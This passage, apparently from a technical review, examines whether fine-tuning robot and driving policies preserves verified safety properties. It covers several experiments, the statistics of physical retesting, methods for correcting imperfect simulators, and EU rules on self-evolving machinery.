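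Gradient descent on the squared error changes k and m in the ratio 0.5 to 1 and stops at k = 0.42 and m = 0.24. The new policy reproduces the demonstrations perfectly. But it also steers left when the robot is in the middle, and a robot that starts at 0.5 goes through the *left* wall on the twelfth step. If the team had also recorded the mirror image at x = −0.5, training would have left m at 0 and raised k to 0.9, which is safe.

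Large policies show a similar effect. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) describes fine-tuning a real ALOHA robot's vision-language-action model on 30 demonstrations of one task, picking up a green cube. Afterward, the model was worse at following instructions and relied more on camera images.

A team's test may also miss the damage. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) took a model that answers questions about images and fine-tuned it on deliberately harmful, racially stereotyped answers. They scored its answers to unrelated questions from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. With their smallest update, the score was 1.2 on text-only questions and 39.1 on questions with images. This model doesn't control a robot, and few robotics teams would train on such data, but anyone who re-tested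 it with text alone would have missed nearly all of the change.

*RL's Razor* (2025) argues that online reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from its own attempts, causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning on examples. A policy trained this way can still lose the ability to do whole tasks.

### Tasks that collapsed in simulation

*Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (Yardımcı and Çoğurcu, 2026) compares three ways of setting how much random noise is added to a policy's actions during training so that it tries new things. The study fine-tuned a vision-language-action model with 450 million weights on seven simulated tasks at once, all from LIBERO-10, a benchmark of long manipulation tasks. The first method kept the noise level fixed, the second learned it along with the policy, and the third adjusted it according to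 how unfamiliar the situation was and how well the policy was expected to do.

A task counted as collapsed if its success rate over the last five tests was less than half its original rate. Before fine-tuning, the average success rate was 64.8%.

| Noise level | Average success afterwards, in three runs | Collapsed tasks out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 31.6%, 47.2%, 51.0% | 4, 1, 0 |
| Learned | 31.7%, 16.9%, 26.2% | 4, 6, 5 |
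| Adjusted to the situation | 58.5%, 56.4%, 58.9% | 0, 0, 0 |

The results don't really support the abstract's claim that tasks can collapse "while the aggregate still looks healthy", because average success fell to 47% or less in every run in the table with a collapsed task. The concern is still reasonable. If all seven tasks started at 64.8% and one fell to zero, the average would be 55.5%, barely below the 56.4% of a run in which no task collapsed. An average in the mid-fifties could therefore mean either a slight decline on every task or the complete loss of one.

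A complete loss is also hard to reverse, because a policy that never succeeds at the task may never again earn the reward that lets an occasionally successful policy improve.

In the study, low-precision storage rounded away many small weight updates, and 96% of the weights in the part that produces actions didn't change over three consecutive training iterations. The total movement was similarly small for all three noise methods, including the one that preserved every task, so a small update doesn't guarantee that behaviour is preserved. Larger updates did look worse, though the study tested them with only one run each of the fixed and adjusted methods. With higher-precision storage, the weights moved three to four times as far, and the fixed method lost all seven tasks while the adjusted method lost three.

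With three runs per method, the difference between fixed and adjusted noise could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). None of the methods improved on the original policy. The study measured task success in simulation, so it shows that online fine-tuning can make a policy unreliable at something it used to do reliably, but not that fine-tuning destroys safety properties.

### Skills that spread to hazardous instructions

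Fine-tuning that makes a policy more capable can also make it dangerous. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) paired safe and hazardous tasks that need nearly the same movements, such as handing a baby a toy and handing a baby a knife. They fine-tuned four vision-language-action models on the safe tasks only, then gave them both the safe and the hazardous instructions.

A simulation experiment compared an early version of each model with the fully trained one. On an instruction to put something harmful, such as medication, into a drinking glass, π0's completion rate rose from 0% to 34%. Its early version was harmless mostly because it couldn't do much. If that version had been tested on the 150 hazardous runs per task that the test protocol prescribes, it would have passed a statistical check for a failure rate of at most 2% at 95% confidence. That result would have been correct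 for the early version, but it would no longer have held after more training on safe tasks.

Completion rates also understate the danger. The fully trained π0 completed 33% of hazardous runs on average, but it reached the point just before the harm in 61%. In many of the runs counted as safe, the robot simply failed at the last step.

The team then tested π0 on a physical Franka Panda arm, running 100 trials for each of five hazardous instructions. A soft mannequin stood in for the baby, the cigarette was unlit, and the power strip was disconnected from the mains.

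| Fine-tuning data | Safe instructions completed | Hazardous instructions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe tasks only | 46.0% | 39.6% |
| Safe tasks and refusals | 47.4% | 0.4% |

For the second row, half of the training examples paired a hazardous instruction with a refusal, in which the arm approaches the objects and then returns to its resting position. Hazardous completions fell from 198 of 500 to 2 of 500, with no loss on the safe tasks. But in simulation, the hazards remaining after this training were concentrated in pairs that look alike, such as handing different objects to a baby. The refusals may have taught the models to recognise certain scenes rather than to judge danger.

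This experiment shows that skills can generalize to instructions outside the training data, and how much the outcome depends on including the safety requirement in that data. It doesn't show the loss of a verified property, because nobody had proved before fine-tuning that π0 would refuse hazardous instructions.

### A van that drove worse after its errors fell

The most direct before-and-after test on hardware used a full-size electric van. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LTF, a driving model that plans a path from three camera views, on 2,667 samples from human-driven trips on local roads.

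They first tested it *open loop*, comparing its planned paths with a driver's on a recorded trip without letting the plans move the van. On streets it hadn't trained on, the average error fell from 1.12 metres to between 0.84 and 0.88. It also passed two automatic checks, one for oversensitivity to image quality and one for ignoring the images.

Then the model drove the van itself along a 143-metre route, with a safety driver who saw only a label, not which version was running. The original model had completed all five of its trips. The fine-tuned one drifted steadily to the right on both of its trips, and the driver had to take over after 71 and 73 metres. The team's rule was to stop testing a configuration after two takeovers in a row. If the two versions were equally good, both failures would fall on the fine-tuned one about one time in 21.

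The average error can't reveal this kind of drift because it ignores direction. Errors to the same side add up as the van moves, whereas errors that alternate between left and right largely cancel. An uncorrected heading error of one degree moves a van 1.1 metres sideways over the 65 metres of straight road at the start of the route. The training samples may also have included few examples of returning to the lane, because a careful driver seldom leaves it.

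The paper's broader statement that "open-loop repair does not certify closed-loop safety" is based on weaker evidence from two separate experiments. In one, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models and tested them open loop on recordings of real driving. In the other, they ran models that they had not fine-tuned closed loop in a simulator. The van test supports the statement much better because the weights changed while the vehicle and route stayed the same. However, that test involved no formal proof, and finishing a short route without a takeover is a narrow test of safety.

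Another of their experiments shows that fine-tuning can improve accuracy and reduce robustness at the same time. They fine-tuned a driving model from simulation on real recordings, and its tracking error eventually fell from 8.0 to 1.4 metres. But after the first 1,000 frames, its plans changed 2.4 times as much in response to darkened images as they had before fine-tuning, and 3.4 times as much in response to compressed ones. A second model, fine-tuned differently, showed no such spike. A property verified for a certain range of image quality could therefore be lost in the first model but kept in the second.

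### When fine-tuning restores a property

The case for fine-tuning is that a policy may already have lost the verified property when it moved from the simulator to the robot. The car that As and colleagues trained to park overshot its spot until it had trained on the real floor, and Daneshmand and colleagues fine-tune behind a safety filter because performance drops in transfer. If a team keeps the old weights in such a case, its proof still holds only for a system that differs from the real robot.

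Fine-tuning can also make a controller pass formal verification after failing it. In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020), the training loss includes the conditions that the verifier later checks. One controller failed verification but passed after the researchers raised one of the safety margins in the loss from 0 to 0.01 and continued training. The proof concerned a mathematical model, but it shows that what the training optimizes for matters more than the fact that the weights change.

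Huang and colleagues divide the gap between a model and its new platform into what fine-tuning can fix and what it can't. Local data can help with unfamiliar streets or lighting, but it can't recover information that the sensors never captured. The proof is that anyone with the better sensor could blur or crop its readings and run the policy designed for the worse one, so the best policy for the worse sensor can never beat the best policy for the better one.

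A model can sometimes infer the missing information from the rest of its input. With images cropped to 60% of their width and height, one fine-tuned model's extra error on turns was about a fifth of the error that fine-tuning had removed without the crop. With images cropped to 30%, it was 77%. More data won't solve delay either, and fine-tuning can make it slightly worse. One adapted model ran 13% slower because the computer had to run the added weights alongside the old ones.

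Whether fine-tuning helps on balance depends on three probabilities. Let f be the chance that the frozen policy breaks the property on the robot, r the chance that fine-tuning repairs it in that case, and h the chance that fine-tuning breaks a property that still held. Fine-tuning makes the property more likely to hold only if

f · r > (1 − f) · h.

If f is 10% and r is 80%, h has to be below 8.9%. If f is 50% and r is still 80%, h only has to be below 80%. The original LTF had completed every trip, so fine-tuning was more likely to cause failures on that route than to fix them. The two verified DDPG policies that mostly crashed the racing car among reflective surfaces had much more room to improve. But r may have been low for them, since the team couldn't train a policy that coped with missing rays even in simulation.

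Fine-tuning should therefore repair the property more than it damages it when the policy visibly fails on the robot, the robot's sensors can detect the cause, and the reward or the data include the property. Failures or near misses must also happen often enough during training for the policy to learn from them. Damage is the more likely result when the policy was already safe and the new objective covers only the task. Rare hazards are the worst case, because they may never come up during fine-tuning.

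### The missing before-and-after experiment

A short search found no experiment that formally verifies a policy in simulation, fine-tunes it on a physical robot and verifies it again. Researchers have done the parts separately. Lu and colleagues checked their policies before and after repairing them, but only in simulation. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the regions that a verifier can certify before and after training, also in a model.

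*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) applied reachability analysis to a trained policy and then ran it in 500 trials on a wheeled Jackal robot. The rate of safe runs was 99.1% in simulation and 99.2% on the robot, even though task success fell from 98.3% to 90.0%. This is encouraging evidence about transfer from simulation to hardware, but the description mentions no further training on the robot.

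The missing experiment could work like this:

1. Train 30 policies in simulation with the same algorithm, and prove the same closed-loop property for each.
2. Make four copies of each policy. Fine-tune three on the robot, with a small, a medium and a large limit on how far the weights may move. Run the fourth for just as many episodes with its weights frozen.
3. Run the verifier on every fine-tuned copy with the original property, model and time limit. Record whether it finds a proof, finds a violation or reaches no answer.
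4. Stop all learning, run every copy on the robot from the same random starting states, and measure the property with external cameras.

The frozen copies are needed because the robot also changes during the experiment. Training doesn't change their weights, so their proofs still hold, and if they start to drive worse, the cause is a change in the robot, such as a worn tyre or a weak battery. The team could add a fifth copy and move its weights in a random direction by the same distance as fine-tuning does, to test whether the harm comes from the size of the update or its direction. They could also include the property in the reward for half of the policies to test how much of the damage comes from leaving it out.

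A "no answer" result doesn't show that an update made a network less safe, since the update may only have made it harder to verify. A network that violates the property in the model may also still satisfy it on the robot. In the corridor, k = 2.25 violates the property in the simulator, where a is 1.2, but satisfies it on the slippery floor, where a is 1.35. The verifier should therefore check each copy a second time against a model that includes the measured reality gap.

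The first round of checks is feasible. Even if each of the 120 proofs took 115 hours of computing, as the slowest racing-car proof did, the round would take about a week on an 80-core machine. If the property could still be proved for all 30 policies after the small updates, the result would show with 95% confidence that such updates break the proof for at most 9.5% of policies, for that robot, property and fine-tuning method.

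## What must be tested again after an update?

The strictest view is that only trials on the physical robot count as evidence, because they include the real floor, sensors and delays. The racing-car and van experiments support this view, since both vehicles failed after passing checks in which the policy never drove them.

Following this view takes a lot of robot time. If earlier trials don't carry over, every update needs 299 new runs without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. At two minutes per run, including the reset, that takes about 10 hours for the 1% bound and 100 hours for the 0.1% bound. A team that updates its policy every week would need 155,740 runs a year for the 0.1% bound, which would occupy one robot for about 5,191 of the year's 8,760 hours.

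Good policies also often fail such a test. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, completes 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a policy must fail at most about once in 5,800 runs. A team can instead plan a test that allows one failure, but that takes 473 runs.

For very rare accidents, the amount of test driving required becomes infeasible. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) describes an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that validating a self-driving car on the road could take billions of miles in the worst case. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule for clean runs, showing that a car does no worse takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would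 need twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and any update during that time would restart the count.

### When old trials still count

Earlier trials count in full if nothing that affects the robot's behaviour has changed, including the weights, the other software, the robot and its surroundings. After an update, some of them may still count. Suppose the robot logged every input to its policy during 299 clean runs. The team can feed those inputs to the new policy on a computer. If the new policy gives exactly the same commands throughout a run, the robot would have moved the same way, so that run also counts for the new policy.

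If the commands differ, the team has to repeat the run from the moment they first differ. Restarting from the beginning would be misleading because, if the two policies differ only when somebody steps in front of the robot, nobody may do so the second time. The run would then show no problems, but it wouldn't have tested the change.

This method suits an update that affects few situations, such as a new skill that leaves the others untouched. Fine-tuning usually changes nearly every command a little, so almost no old run qualifies. Counting the old runs anyway would mean assuming that small differences in commands stay harmless, and the corridor robot shows that they may not. Worst-case trials of a fixed safety guard remain valid after any update to the policy.

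### Correcting a simulator with paired runs

A simulator can reduce the number of physical trials even if nobody trusts it, provided that the team measures its errors. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, present a method for this called SureSim. It uses *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical technique for combining a few reliable measurements with many cheap predictions. In its simplest form, it works like this:

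1. The team draws situations at random from those the robot will meet, such as different objects and starting positions.
2. For n of these situations, it runs the policy both on the robot, with result Y, and in the simulator, with result f.
3. For N further situations, it runs only the simulator.
4. It adds the average simulated result to the average error in the paired runs:

estimate = (average of f over the N runs) + (average of Y − f over the n pairs).

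The estimate is correct on average however biased the simulator is, because the second term removes any bias from the first.

Suppose a delivery robot fails in 4% of 10,000 simulated runs. In 100 paired runs, the real robot fails nine times and the simulated one five times. The difference is 4 percentage points, and adding it as a correction to the simulated rate gives an estimated real failure rate of 8%. If both failed together in four of the pairs, the 95% interval is roughly 8% plus or minus 4.8 points. The 100 real runs alone give 9% plus or minus 5.6 points, and narrowing that margin to 4.8 would take about 139 real runs in total.

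The gain depends on the simulator failing in the same situations as the robot, not just equally often. If the two had never failed in the same pair, the estimate would still be 8%, but the margin would grow to 7.3 points, and the team would have done better to ignore the simulator.

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) limits this harm by multiplying the simulated results by a weight that is close to zero when the simulator is uninformative. With the best weight and plenty of simulated runs, the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. A correlation of 0.5 therefore saves about a quarter of the physical trials, and 0.9 saves about four fifths.

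### How many physical trials this has saved

Badithela and colleagues tested a Franka Panda arm that had learned to put a tomato on a plate on how well it handled about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They also tested the vision-language-action model π0 after fine-tuning it on seven objects. *Sim2Val* estimated how close a self-driving car comes to other vehicles at intersections and how accurately a quadruped follows speed commands.

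| Test | Correlation | Real tests used | Real tests needed without simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, tomato policy | 0.72 | 60 objects | More than 80 |
| Arm, π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 60 | More than 75 |
| Arm, π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 60 | No saving |
| Car at intersections | 0.995 | 138 | 807 |
| Quadruped, raw simulator output | 0.07 | 200 | 201 |
| Quadruped, with a learned correction | 0.62 | 200 | About 212 |

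The two π0 results show that simulation may not reliably reduce retesting. The simulator predicted which runs would go well mainly because the fourth starting position was hard for both the real and the simulated arm. Once the team left that position out, the simulator no longer predicted which runs would go well.

SureSim's intervals also depend on the assumption that the extra simulated objects resemble the real ones. Badithela and colleagues took the extra objects from a separate library of 3D models and removed those with no real counterpart, so the assumption is plausible but unproven.

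The car has by far the highest correlation, but its simulator reconstructed scenes from real drives under the same policy. An updated policy will depart from those recordings, which may lower the correlation.

For the quadruped, Luo and colleagues trained a small network to predict real errors from simulated ones. They write that matching the result without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests, but this figure leaves out the paired runs used to train the network. The variance fell by only about 6%, equivalent to adding about 12 runs to the 200.

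Scoring runs in more detail can reduce the number of hardware trials more than simulation does. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a test that records how much of a task the robot completed and needs about 45% fewer hardware trials than a test that records only success or failure. In one comparison, 18 graded trials established a difference that took 80 pass-or-fail trials. A safety team could similarly record the robot's smallest distance from the wall in each run, which would reveal an update that makes near misses more common. But the average of those distances doesn't give the collision rate.

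### What the next update needs

The correction in SureSim applies only to one policy in one simulator. Suppose an update lowers the delivery robot's simulated failure rate from 4% to 2% but raises its real rate from 8% to 10%. A team that reuses the old correction of 4 points will estimate a real rate of 6% and conclude that the robot has improved. The gap between the simulated and real rates has doubled to 8 points, and the team can detect this only with new paired runs.

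Test data from earlier versions can still make estimates of a new version's performance more precise. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict a driving policy's performance from the situation and some easy-to-collect measurements. They trained it on 1,000 tests of each of five earlier versions, then corrected its predictions with 200 tests of the newest version. The resulting estimate had 38.4% lower variance than one based on those 200 tests alone. Matching that variance without the older data would take about 325 tests of the newest version.

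The old versions affect only the quality of the predictions, so the estimate stays unbiased even if the new policy behaves differently. That makes this a sounder way to reuse old trials than adding them to the count. But the "real" results in this experiment came from a driving simulator, so it doesn't show that the method would reduce the testing needed on the road. Luo and colleagues also tested block stacking with a real arm, where 5,000 simulated runs of a different policy also reduced the variance of the estimate from 100 real runs. In both cases, the fresh tests have to come from the conditions in which the robot will work.

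### Why a 1% bound still takes 299 runs

These savings apply to estimates of average performance, but not to the 299 failure-free runs needed to bound the failure rate at 1%. Suppose a robot fails in just over 1% of physical runs, always in situations where it succeeds in simulation. If none of the paired runs includes such a situation, the results look the same as those of a robot that never fails. A method that is valid for any simulator, however inaccurate, therefore needs as many failure-free physical runs as one that uses no simulator.

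Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, have a method with this kind of validity. For each possible failure rate μ, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against μ being the true rate. After each real run, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(y − μ),

where y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and λ is the stake. If the wealth reaches 20, the method rejects μ at 95% confidence. A collection of simulators helps to choose each stake, but only real runs change the wealth. Bad simulators therefore lead to poor bets and wide intervals, but not to false confidence.

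For μ = 1%, the largest permitted bet on safety multiplies the wealth by 1/0.99 after each clean run and loses everything after a failure. Even with this bet, the wealth takes 299 clean runs to reach 20. When outcomes vary more, choosing the stakes well helps a great deal. Chen and Weng report intervals 51.6% narrower on average than those of competing methods, excluding SureSim, but only 10% narrower with ten real samples or fewer. The method also lets a team check the results after every run and stop at any time, which would invalidate an ordinary fixed-size test.

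*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) presents an earlier version that produces a single estimate instead of an interval. This version also assumes a fixed policy, so an estimate for the old weights doesn't establish how well the new ones perform.

A team that does fewer than 299 physical runs has to assume something about the simulator. For example, if the simulator also fails in at least half of the situations where the robot fails, the real failure rate is at most twice the simulated one. Then 598 simulated runs without a failure are enough for the 1% bound, with no physical runs. This assumption would have been badly wrong for the racing car, because its LiDAR model missed every reflection. Checking the assumption requires a collection of real failures, and an update can introduce kinds of failure that the collection doesn't contain.

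### Choosing the better policy in simulation

Teams also use simulation to decide whether a new policy is better than the old one. This is less demanding because the simulator only has to rank the policies correctly. *Physical AI* describes two common measures of agreement. Pearson correlation measures how closely simulated and real success rates follow a straight line. Mean maximum rank violation penalises a simulator for ranking policies in the wrong order, in proportion to the difference in their real success rates. If the simulator ranks a policy with 60% real success above one with 80%, the violation is 0.2.

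Kadian and colleagues (2020) compared how navigation policies performed in a simulator and on a wheeled robot. The correlation between success rates in the two settings was only 0.18, largely because the policies had learned to slide along simulated walls. Changing the simulator's settings raised the correlation to 0.84. A poor simulator can therefore sometimes be fixed, but someone must run the physical robot to find out what is wrong.

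Later results are mostly better. Badithela and colleagues cite SIMPLER, a simulation benchmark whose ranking of vision-language-action models matched their real-world ranking. *Physical AI* reports a correlation of 0.78 for WorldGym, which predicts what would happen by generating video instead of calculating the physics.

*DreamFAR* (2026) presents another learned simulator and compares it with a real robot on tasks such as folding a T-shirt. The correlation was 0.71 across only six combinations of policy and task. The 95% interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.97, so the result is compatible with no relationship. The simulator also tended to show more progress than the robot made. In one folding run, the simulation reached each stage 5 to 10 seconds before the robot did.

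Such optimism can leave the ranking intact but make the absolute success rate useless for safety. *No Free Checker* (2026) calls the missing requirement *outcome preservation*, meaning that a generated run must succeed or fail as the real one would. *RoboWorld* (2026) says it is still underexplored how well video-based evaluation reproduces real rankings across varied tasks.

A high correlation between simulated and real results across policies also doesn't imply a correlation across runs of the same policy, which SureSim needs. A simulator may show that one policy is much better than another without predicting which runs of either policy will fail.

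The versions before and after an update are usually much alike, which makes them harder to rank. According to the calculation in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, detecting a 20-point difference on hardware takes 57 matched pairs of runs. If the share of pairs with different outcomes stays the same, detecting a two-point difference takes roughly a hundred times as many pairs. A simulator can easily provide that many runs, but its error is often much larger than two points. The SimVerity experiments suggest checking that error separately for each property.

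### What the rules count as a change

Under European law, the need for retesting depends heavily on whether the manufacturer planned the update. The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, was written to apply from January 2027. It requires an independent assessment before sale when a safety function relies on machine learning with "self-evolving" behaviour. The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover how that behaviour is meant to evolve. Fine-tuning within the limits covered by that assessment is a planned change.

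The regulation treats a machine as substantially modified if the change was unplanned, creates a hazard or increases a risk, and makes further protective measures necessary. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's obligations, so the fine-tuned robot is in effect a new product. An unplanned update that increases a risk but requires no new protective measures doesn't meet this definition and is the closest to being unregulated, although employers still have general duties to keep their equipment safe.

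These rules concern safety functions, so if a fixed guard performs the safety function and the learning policy only chooses where to go, the manufacturer can argue that only the guard needs the independent assessment.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes a similar distinction for *high-risk* systems, which include AI safety components in machines that require an independent assessment. A change is substantial, and requires a new assessment, if it was not planned for in the original one and it affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider defined in advance and documented in the original assessment are not substantial. These can include fine-tuning a policy. The Act's duties start in stages and legislators can amend the dates, so manufacturers should check the current consolidated text.

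ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, isn't legally binding by itself, so it can't make a fine-tuned policy a new product. But a manufacturer that uses it to demonstrate safety has to check whether the update changes anything in that demonstration. In the opinion piece *We know how to build smarter robots*, Kolhar (2026), who tests humanoids at Figure AI, writes that researchers have already found gaps in how the 2025 edition treats AI-driven humanoids and mobile robot arms.

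*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety. The report offers guidance rather than requirements, so it does not regulate policy updates, although the law may still require a new assessment.

### Planned changes or renewed assessment

Manufacturers can argue that delay is dangerous too. Suppose an update would lower a robot's failure rate from 2% to 0.5%, but a new assessment takes ten weeks. A fleet that does 1,000 jobs a week would have about 150 more failures during that time. Manufacturers can therefore argue that the assessor should approve the update procedure once, including its limits on the weights, its tests and its method for restoring an old version. Kolhar similarly recommends testing both the mechanism that updates the policy and the one that detects the robot's uncertainty.

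A team can test an update procedure by sampling the updates it produces. If 299 independent updates each complete one test run without failure, the team can be 95% confident that the average failure rate across such updates is below 1%.

An assessor can reply that people work beside one particular policy, which may fail far more often than the average. Suppose one update in 500 makes every robot that receives it fail on every run. The average failure rate is then only 0.2%, and the procedure passes this test 55% of the time. Such an update can look acceptable beforehand, as the fine-tuned van did when it passed its automatic checks and then drifted off course. The manufacturer also writes the plan, and a vague plan could cover almost any change.

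The assessor's case is strongest when a plan doesn't test each new version on hardware before release. How long that test takes depends mainly on whether the robots share their weights. If 100 robots receive the same update and run at the same time, three supervised two-minute runs on each provide 300 runs in about six minutes, which the manufacturer can hardly argue is a dangerous delay. The resulting bound applies to the fleet as a whole, so a worn robot may do worse.

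If robots learn separately, each one needs its own 299 test runs after every round of updates. The manufacturer then has a much stronger argument for planned changes, but needs a guarantee that doesn't depend on testing each policy, such as a fixed guard or a certified region of weights.
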